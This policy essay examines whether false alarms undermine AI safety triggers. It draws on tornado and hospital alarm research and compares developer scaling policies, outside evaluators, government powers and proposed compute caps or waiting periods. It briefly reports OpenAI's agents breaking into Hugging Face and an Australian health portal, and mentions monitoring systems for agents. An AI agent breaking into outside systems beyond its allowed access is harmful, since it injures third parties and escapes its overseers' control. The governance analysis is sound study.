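The town of Carnation seems to fit the hypothesis that false alarms weaken the response to later warnings. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* quotes a resident who no longer trusts the evacuation alarm and would wait to find out whether it was real. Each time it sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and nobody joined him. But people sometimes ignore first warnings too, so to test the hypothesis, researchers have to compare people who have had many false alarms with people who have had fewer.

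### Tornado warnings

The US National Weather Service tracks its false-alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that turn out to be false. For tornado warnings this is about 75 percent, though it varies from place to place. (The false-alarm rate in earlier sections was instead the share of harmless models that a test flagged.)

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used local variation in false-alarm ratios to study tornado deaths and injuries between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. This is a large effect, but the study didn't observe what people did after a warning. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in unmeasured ways.

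Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone for *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), within about a month of 17 tornadoes or warnings, and asked what they had done. Their results imply that if a county's false-alarm ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18 percent lower, with a 95 percent interval from 6 to 29 percent. For example, if 60 percent of people would act at the lower ratio, about 55 percent would act at the higher one. The odds of sheltering instead of doing nothing were about 39 percent lower. However, the response rate was only 11 percent, and a few unusual places among the 17 could have produced the pattern.

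*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four online surveys of about 4,000 people in the southeastern states. For the same 10-point increase, its estimates of the change in the odds of acting range from a 3 percent fall to a 15 percent rise in one pair of surveys, and from a 6 percent fall to a 13 percent rise in the other. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement with Trainor and colleagues.

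One possible reason is that false alarms were so common in the Southeast, where the average false-alarm ratio was about 87 percent and about three in ten participants lived in counties where every warning had been false. An increase from 90 to 100 percent may matter less than one from 50 to 60. Lim and colleagues also relied on memories that could be much older than a month. Together, the three studies make a modest cry-wolf effect more likely than none, but they don't establish its size.

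The Weather Service has acted as if the effect is real. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters raised their threshold for warnings, although their skill hadn't changed. As a result, they were more likely to miss tornadoes and gave residents less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit. But his study with Sutter had found that false alarms and lead time had about equal effects on casualties, which suggested that the service couldn't save lives just by accepting shorter lead times in exchange for fewer false alarms, or the reverse. Lim and colleagues also cite research in which both missed tornadoes and false alarms lowered trust in the Weather Service. An AI developer that raises a trigger's threshold to protect its credibility may therefore gain nothing unless it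 also has a better test.

### Why people misjudge the false-alarm ratio

Participants in the southeastern surveys thought about 39 percent of local warnings were false, less than half the true figure. Their guesses were almost uncorrelated with the actual ratio in their county. Nearly two-thirds of the people Trainor and colleagues interviewed rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, though the official ratio was above 50 percent in most of the areas.

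One explanation is that nobody tells the public when a tornado warning was false. People also mean different things by "false alarm". The Weather Service counts a warning as false if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force, but a resident whose fence blew down in the storm may think the warning was right. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define the term, 41 percent described a reasonable warning that didn't come true, and 35 percent described a warning issued without good reason. Trust also matters, since people who trusted their local forecasters reported fewer false alarms.

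In the southeastern surveys, people who perceived more false alarms were slightly more likely to have acted on a warning, perhaps because those who shelter every time are more likely to notice when nothing happens. More than half of participants said that a false alarm would make them more likely to follow the next warning, but their answers are weak evidence of what they would do.

The public will find it even harder to count false alarms from AI developers, because it can remain unclear for years whether a precautionary activation like the one for Claude Opus 4 was necessary. People will probably judge such an activation by how much they trust the company and whether the precaution seemed reasonable. A developer can help by publishing its later test results, including any that suggest the precaution was unnecessary.

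### Hospital alarms

Hospital staff face frequent false alarms. In 2014, Barbara Drew and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco reported that bedside monitors in five intensive care units had produced more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days. About 380,000 of these made a sound, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. The team checked 12,671 alarms that signalled an abnormal heart rhythm and judged 89 percent of them false.

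Drew and colleagues counted alarms but didn't measure how staff reacted. Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia later filmed nurses at work and found that the nurses responded more slowly when they had received more unnecessary alarms in the previous two hours. Workload may explain some of the delay, since a nurse dealing with one alarm can't answer another.

A capability threshold that fires once or twice a year won't exhaust anyone, and a developer can assign a whole team to investigate it. Tornado warnings are a closer comparison, since participants in the southeastern surveys lived in counties that averaged about 2.5 warnings a year.

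Hospitals are a better comparison for the systems that monitor AI agents, because these systems may raise many alerts a day. Alert fatigue is one possible reason OpenAI was slow to stop its training run on 20 September, but to judge this, outsiders would need to know how many harmless alerts the same staff had seen.

### Giving a probability with the warning

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested whether fewer false alarms would make people more willing to follow advice. Volunteers played a road manager who decides each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was above 20 percent. A computer program gave advice, and the experimenters varied how cautious it was. The table shows the program's record over 60 nights, 18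 of them freezing.

| The program advised salting if the chance of freezing was at least | Times it advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 |

Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people were less likely to follow a program's advice about freezing weather when 68 percent of its alarms were false than when 64 percent were. The effect was moderate, and it wasn't purely a loss of trust, because the more cautious program gave worse advice. Lowering the false-alarm rate slightly from 64 percent made no significant difference. People made worse decisions with the most cautious and the least cautious advice. Telling them the probability of freezing improved both their decisions and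 their willingness to follow the advice.

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) found something similar in a game of 100 rounds. In each round, players could pay for protection against a possible loss of 100 tokens or take the risk. If protection cost 75 tokens, taking the risk was usually better, so a warning had to persuade players to change their usual choice. When paying was the better choice, players paid 88 percent of the time if they saw the probability of a loss, 82 percent if they saw both the probability and a recommendation, and only 62 percent if they saw just the recommendation.

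False alarms made players less likely to follow later warnings, especially when players saw only a recommendation. The results imply that each false alarm lowered the odds of following the next warning by about 9 percent with a bare recommendation, and by about 5 percent if players saw the probability. This makes sense, because a forecaster who gives a 30 percent chance of freezing hasn't been proved wrong if the night stays mild. In a second experiment, Bolton and Katok explained how they calculated the recommendations, but found little evidence that the explanation could replace giving the probability.

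An AI developer could announce, for example, that it puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 15 percent and applies certain safeguards above 10 percent. That is much more informative than saying it "cannot rule out" the capability, which could mean a 1 percent chance or a 40 percent chance. With a graded trigger, the developer could apply stronger measures at higher probabilities, so that people wouldn't read every early step as a claim that catastrophe was near.

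This may work less well for AI than it did in the experiments. Players got accurate probabilities and saw the outcome at once, while a developer's estimates would be rough and possibly self-serving. At two announcements a year, each with a stated chance of 15 percent, collecting 20 cases would take ten years, and about three of them should turn out to be true alarms. Graded triggers would also fire more often at their lower levels, so it seems sensible to send the mildest alerts only to specialists and regulators.

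### GPT-2's staged release

Critics who think AI developers raise false alarms often cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam, so at first it released only a version about a twelfth of the size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". By then, news headlines had called the model too dangerous to release, and some researchers had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and making the model harder to study.

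OpenAI had described the decision as an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. Defenders argue that the delay did little harm, gave outsiders time to study misuse, and let developers practise caution before models became more dangerous. The delay could hardly have lasted much longer anyway, since two other researchers published their own version of the full-sized model in August.

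The alarm about GPT-2 itself was probably false. Anyone could download the full model after November 2019, and no known catastrophe followed. The alarm was more accurate as a warning about text generators in general, because later models made convincing spam and fake news cheap to produce.

It is much harder to show that the GPT-2 warning made people ignore later ones. It gave critics an example, but some might have been just as sceptical without it. Five years later, sixteen companies still agreed in Seoul to set thresholds for severe risks.

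### How much credibility is at stake?

The triggers that fired in 2025 and 2026 don't settle the question either. The hypothesis predicts that responses weaken over time, but developers' responses became stronger, from extra safeguards at release for Claude Opus 4 to a pause in some internal work on Astra. However, the evidence of danger had also become stronger, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in the meantime. A fair test would compare how people respond to similar evidence after different numbers of false alarms. Developers could test their own staff by sending occasional drill alerts and recording whether responses slow after repeated false alarms.

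The rule for deciding when to act should add lost credibility to C, the cost of a false alarm. In the earlier example, an alarm has a 19 percent chance of being true and acting on a true alarm saves 100 times C, so acting on an alarm is worth about 18 times C on average. If a false alarm makes people 5 percentage points less likely to act on the next one, about the drop in the tornado example, the lost credibility adds about 0.9 times C. This raises the probability needed to justify acting from 1 percent to about 1.9 percent.

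If the 5-point drop lasted for the next ten alarms, the bar for acting would be about 9 percent, so the developer should still act on a 19 percent chance. A 20-point drop that lasted as long would raise the bar to about 27 percent, and the developer should then ignore the alarm. Keeping quiet to protect credibility therefore makes sense only if false alarms do large and lasting damage, which the tornado studies don't show.

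## Who decides that a trigger has fired, and who can change it?

Whether a fired trigger justifies a delay depends partly on whose losses are counted. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each run most of the tests on their own models and decide what the results mean, and each would lose money from a delay.

OpenAI's staff report their test results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior employees appointed by the company's leadership. Under the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, this group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. When OpenAI changed its corporate structure in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's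 attorney general that the committee could also halt a release that the framework's thresholds would permit. The committee can therefore act on a danger that no trigger covers, although it relies on the company for most of its information.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework gives these decisions to internal councils, which approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold. Google can put a model that has reached a critical capability level on general release only after one of its governance bodies accepts the argument that the model is safe enough.

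At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with the policy, and staff can report possible violations anonymously. The company explains its decisions in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe two situations that require further approval or review. If Anthropic goes ahead partly because its model adds little to the risk that rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic and can appoint some of its directors. If a model is "highly capable" and Anthropic has heavily redacted the public report, an outside reviewer must examine the report. A highly capable model must be able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security.

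In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust two more powers. The trust can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. These powers make it harder for Anthropic to hide a weak argument, but they don't let the trust stop a release.

### Why the promise gets harder to keep

Suppose a young company has annual revenue of $100 million and promises to halt for six months if a certain trigger fires. It thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the trigger will fire within three years. If a halt would cost it half a year's revenue, the promise has an expected cost of $5 million at its current revenue. In return, the company immediately gets a better reputation and finds it easier to hire people who care about safety.

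Three years later, the company earns $40 billion a year and the trigger has a 50 percent chance of firing soon. The expected cost is now $10 billion, 2,000 times what it was. A factor of 5 comes from the higher probability and a factor of 400 from the company's growth. The company has already received most of the benefits of making the promise, and it won't lose all of them if it breaks it.

Economists call this problem time inconsistency, where the plan that looked best in advance is no longer the one the planner wants to follow. A borrower faces the same temptation but can't change the loan contract without the lender's agreement. A developer can rewrite its own policy, or keep it and avoid concluding that the trigger has fired. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic cited this second temptation as one reason for its 2026 rewrite. Crossing a higher threshold would have required very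 costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed it.

### How Anthropic rewrote its policy

Anthropic described its earlier policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The company was supposed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability.

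Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company had to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance as those safeguards. If no temporary measure did, the company had to withdraw the model or, if the problem was security, delete its weights.

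Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. It divides safeguards into those Anthropic will maintain whatever its rivals do and those it recommends for the whole industry. The first group includes the protections Anthropic already used against chemical and biological weapons. The second includes security strong enough to stop state-backed attackers from stealing a model's weights, which Anthropic had previously committed to for more capable models.

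Anthropic replaced the old promises with the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals on which it grades its own progress. The company says these goals are not hard commitments. One was to start ambitious research projects on information security, which it had done by April. Anthropic also promised to try to match any rival's safeguard that is more effective and costs about the same. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, though any company can do so without a policy.

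Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change. The first was the "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds, since an uncertain test result was unlikely to persuade governments and other companies to act. The second was that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. For example, the research organisation RAND judged its highest security level "currently not possible" and said it would probably require help from the national security community.

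Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. It also thinks the old policy achieved a good deal, since Anthropic built better classifiers for blocking weapons requests in order to comply.

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer set out the general form of if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. Williams and Freund report that he described the move away from implied promises to pause as the biggest change in the new version. He emphasised how much effort the existing protections had taken, and said that sufficient regulation looked unlikely.

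Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later became more positive. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Because a pause would have set the company back, it would have been a credible sign of alarm. A report that calls the risk unacceptable but justifies the release anyway will attract less attention. They also fear that other developers will copy the weaker promises without the new reports. Even so, they think it was better to change the promise honestly than to leave it in place and break it. The alternatives they consider are pausing and falling behind, or keeping the promise and using its escape clause, which would have encouraged Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding.

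Anthropic could instead have kept the trigger and let the trust grant a public waiver, with reasons and an expiry date. The company could still have gone ahead if pausing made no sense, but people with no shares in it would have had to agree.

Some of the other criticisms are weaker now than in early 2026. Williams and Freund objected that outside review applied only in narrow circumstances, but the trust can now ask for it. They also argued that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive did so in November.

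### What if a rival doesn't comply?

Anthropic's old promise always had exceptions. Its first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version required much less. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then also press the US government to act.

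OpenAI has a similar clause, which lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the overall risk has really changed. It must also conclude that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer. Under it, the company's adoption of some measures depends on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

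The argument for these clauses is that stopping one careful developer prevents little harm if attackers can use a rival's model instead. But the clauses also make the common standard depend on the least careful developer. If five developers each have an independent 90 percent chance of complying, and one lapse releases the others from their commitments, the standard has only a 59 percent chance of holding.

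A developer also has to judge its rival's safeguards mostly from the outside, and it has a commercial reason to think poorly of them. OpenAI's requirement to announce an adjustment helps, because the rival can then dispute the claim about its safeguards. Requiring someone other than OpenAI to confirm that claim would help more.

Before Version 3.0, Anthropic started from strong safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will add to them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. Both policies are conditional, but they can lead to different results. If every developer promises to strengthen its safeguards once the others have, they can all wait indefinitely without breaking their promises.

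### When is a revision an escape?

A developer that could never revise a trigger would be stuck with its early mistakes, such as Anthropic's original threshold for autonomous replication.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers check whether standards have slipped by asking what commitments they would have written a few years ago, and then do whatever those commitments would have required. The commitment it imagines for 2020 requires a pause if AI systems show what looks like deceptive behaviour, break out of containment in a toy example, or have some ability to act as agents. The essay argues that models have now done all of these things or come close, so developers should pause at least until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the developers have put them in place. In its view, a model that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to pause, even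 if the evidence is disputed.

The test is useful because people get used to each small step. But anyone can invent a strict promise after the fact, and some of the imagined triggers would have been poor ones. For example, pausing over the first models with some ability to act as agents, such as by booking a flight or editing a file, would probably have been a false alarm. The proposed pause might also never end, since researchers may never agree.

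A fairer test is whether the developer's original wording allowed for its reason for changing the promise. Anthropic's change to the replication threshold passes, because it rested on a new view of which abilities were dangerous. Dropping the pause commitment does worse. Anthropic mainly cited the disadvantages of acting alone and the lack of help from governments, and didn't claim to have found that the models were less dangerous than it had expected. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to take rivals into account only in an extreme emergency, so ordinary competition wouldn't have qualified, though it might have under the second version.

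Version 3.0 removed the threshold for automating entry-level research two weeks after Anthropic admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed it. Crossing it would have required the company to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned AI to acceptable levels. Anthropic kept the next threshold, for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, but weakened the required response from protecting against state-backed thieves to pursuing the relevant goals in its roadmap.

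The difference began to matter in practice when Anthropic declared in November that this threshold had been met. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the company did postpone pretraining of its next model from November to January so that it could protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. This may have been a sensible precaution, but without an agreed condition for ending the delay, outsiders can't tell whether six weeks was enough.

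Version 3.0 therefore looks like an escape from the pause commitment, although an unusually open one. Anthropic published its reasons, kept the safeguards it already had, and made the change before declaring any of the higher thresholds crossed.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider can't challenge a developer's decision without seeing the evidence behind it. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI then made the same commitment.

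CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can object to a redaction in public, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

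Other evaluators get less access. At the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, they investigate a narrow question and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report at this level. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without permission, subject to the same kind of redactions as METR.

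The terms were difficult to negotiate. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Information about how a company trains a model can be both commercially valuable and relevant to the model's risks, so companies and reviewers will often disagree in good faith about what to remove. Mowshowitz praises the original commitment but thinks it hasn't been fully met in practice, since the evaluators have less access than an employee would.

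The developers also choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, which removes one conflict of interest. But an organisation that hopes to be invited back still has a reason to soften its criticism. The trust's power to approve reviewers could reduce this problem for formal reviews of Risk Reports.

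None of these evaluators can declare that a trigger has fired. METR's opinion about Anthropic's July models had no automatic consequence. A developer could give such opinions automatic consequences without revealing its trade secrets. For example, it could agree that if its evaluators think a model has probably crossed a threshold, the stronger safeguards apply until the developer persuades them otherwise.

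### What can governments enforce?

If a large developer breaks its published framework, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and it can choose which promises to include. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, so breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy doesn't necessarily break the law. Mowshowitz complains that this gives the company one document for the law and another "for real".

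Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for outside auditors. Auditors can find that a developer ignored its own rules, which a self-assessment might not reveal. An audit is less useful if those rules let the developer decide what counts as a significant risk, because almost any decision can then comply with them.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since August 2026, it has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. It can also evaluate a model itself and, if the concerns are serious enough, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. For the company with $40 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.2 billion, far less than the $20 billion a six-month halt would cost, so the power to take a model off the European market is probably the more effective threat.

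The Commission also has to learn that something has gone wrong. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the scope of this duty is uncertain. OpenAI didn't report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. It hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the June break-in at the Australian health portal.

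The US federal government had no comparable power in late 2026. Under September's White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. Amodei welcomed it while warning that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments could put the public at risk.

Amodei had already called for a federal agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models. The Decoder reports that in June he wanted it to resemble the Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation, including mandatory testing and embedded evaluators. InfoCom reports that government agencies or licensed third parties would run the tests. The government could block a model's training as well as its release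 if its capabilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

| Who | What can they inspect? | Can they stop a release? | Can they stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Most of what the company's risk teams see | No | No |
| California | Published frameworks and required reports | No, but it can seek penalties | No |
| European Commission | The model, through its own evaluations | Yes, in the EU | No express power |
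| US government, under Amodei's proposal | Test results and risk assessments | Yes | Yes |

The power over training matters because some harm can happen before release, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. It is also the hardest power to use well, because an agency would have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet, probably with information from the company that wants to train it. Mowshowitz thinks mandatory tests and audits are worth trying but worries that they may lack real enforcement, and he wants Anthropic to explain how to provide it.

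Others think the proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who, with Senator Bernie Sanders, has proposed banning superintelligent AI. Amodei still rejects a general pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would get ahead.

Congress may be more receptive to AI legislation in 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that federal legislation has largely stalled under the Republicans, but that Democrats will take control of both chambers in January. President Trump could still oppose them, as he has argued that strict rules would slow American progress and help China catch up.

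### A contract with an AI trigger

Microsoft and OpenAI had a trigger that a court could have enforced, although its purpose was commercial. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its technology from before artificial general intelligence (AGI) to Microsoft. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the new technology.

The two companies therefore needed to know what counted as AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This describes the goal fairly well, but it would be very hard to argue over in court. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the companies tried to make the definition more precise. According to a news report from December 2024, under an agreement from the previous year,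 OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only once it had developed systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is a poor proxy for AGI. A company could earn $100 billion from a popular assistant that fell well short of human ability, while a far more capable system might earn little if competitors drove down prices. The reported wording also referred to the ability to generate profits, so the companies could have disagreed about whether a system would eventually earn that much.

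In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI changed who would decide whether AGI had been reached and made that trigger much less important. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would have to verify it (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

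In February 2026, the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they announced new terms. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive but still ran through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, subject to a total cap, would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison infers from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Verge reached the same conclusion, although the announcement didn't say so outright.

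Both companies had billions of dollars at stake and could afford excellent lawyers, yet they replaced most of the trigger with dates and a cap on payments. A date is much easier to verify than the arrival of AGI. Dates worked for them because they were dividing up money, but would work less well in a safety commitment, where the danger may not arrive on a set date.

The expert panel is a better model for safety triggers, but a safety panel would also need the power to open its own review and enough access to know when to do so. OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so Microsoft mainly needed protection against a false declaration, and a panel that could only confirm or reject OpenAI's declaration was enough. A developer usually stands to lose when a safety trigger fires, so the greater risk is that the trigger doesn't fire when it should.

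## Would a fixed limit work better than a trigger?

A fixed limit is a restriction that applies all the time, so nobody has to prove that a model is dangerous before developers slow down. Some researchers want safety rules to work this way. Microsoft and OpenAI made a similar change when they tied their contract to dates, after which they mostly no longer had to agree on whether AGI had arrived.

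The rule for acting on an alarm shows when a fixed limit makes sense. Suppose 5 percent of new models are dangerous, and the available tests can't distinguish them from harmless ones. A trigger based on those tests is useless, so the only options are to restrict every model or none. Restricting them all is better if M, the loss avoided by acting on a true alarm, is more than 19 times C, the loss caused by acting on a false one. With a good test, a trigger could leave most of the harmless models unrestricted. The case for a fixed limit therefore gets stronger as tests get worse and as C gets smaller.

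### Caps, waiting periods and delays

One kind of fixed limit caps the compute that a company uses to make its models more capable. *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 paper by the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, suggests requiring US developers to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for improving their models. Because a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from other research, companies would have to publish most of the code and all the results from the safety share. If a company used that share to improve its models, its rivals could copy the work.

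In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log and classify every job on their chips, then publish the totals after an independent audit. They roughly estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15 percent of compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly speeding up its own improvement) by a year.

The company in the example spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research, so the cap would cut its research compute by a factor of about 4.3. If total compute tripled every year, research compute would return to its old level in about 16 months and then keep growing. A cap on the share of compute therefore delays progress but doesn't stop it.

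A cap on the growth of compute would have a more lasting effect. In the theoretical model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so a horizon that doubled every 4 months would instead double every 8. But the model rules out an explosion driven by better software alone, which is one thing supporters of caps worry about.

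A waiting period instead restricts what a developer may do with a new model. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed that US law bar companies, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version that exempts safety work.

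A developer can also schedule a delay. Anthropic postponed pretraining for six weeks, and it says no incident prompted this. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company moved staff to security work and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

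### How much time would they buy?

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects of Amodei's measures using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. The table shows both sets of results.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
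|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are this short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Suppose the old model doubles the speed of research and the new one would multiply it by 2.2. The company does as much research in 60 days with the old model as it would in about 55 days with the new one, so it loses only 5 or 6 days. If the new model would quadruple the speed instead, the company would lose 30 days. These losses add up over successive models, so a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days.

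Lifland's median estimate is that the six-week delay to pretraining set progress back by only 2 to 3 days, since Anthropic's other research continued. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right, since six weeks can matter a great deal commercially while barely delaying dangerous capabilities. The main safety benefit was probably the security work.

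These figures depend on generous assumptions. Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day wait starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model. He assumes that the developer keeps up the 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress. His figures are medians of wide distributions, and he calls those for the longer wait highly uncertain. Gould and Bostock's results come from the same group's model, so they aren't independent confirmation.

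The underlying forecasts are also disputed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project predicted that full automation of AI research would probably arrive in 2027 without a deliberate slowdown. It had moved its forecasts earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter real research tasks than such forecasts imply. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, the company METR studied, so both findings may be correct.

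If Naam is right, a waiting period would gain even less time, but developers would also give up less by waiting, because a new model would add little to research. The AI Futures Project considers this an advantage, since people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to object. A compute cap doesn't have this advantage, because it also slows research by people.

### Which models have to wait?

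Amodei's waiting period would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". Somebody has to decide what counts as significant, so the waiting period still needs a trigger.

If the rule covered only models at least 20 percent more capable than the previous one, on some agreed measure, a company that released a series of upgrades, each 5 percent better than the last, would never have to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) avoids this by comparing each new model with the last one that completed its wait. The fourth upgrade would then be about 22 percent better and would have to wait. Developers would also give an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model's weights at the start of the wait, so they couldn't swap in a different model later. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of a particular version, for example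 to counter another model that was already causing damage.

The waiting period that the AI Futures Project prefers is based on a model's age, so it doesn't require measuring capability. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. Auditors would still have to decide which activities count as AI research. Larsen and Dean's cap has a similar problem, and they admit capabilities research is hard to define precisely.

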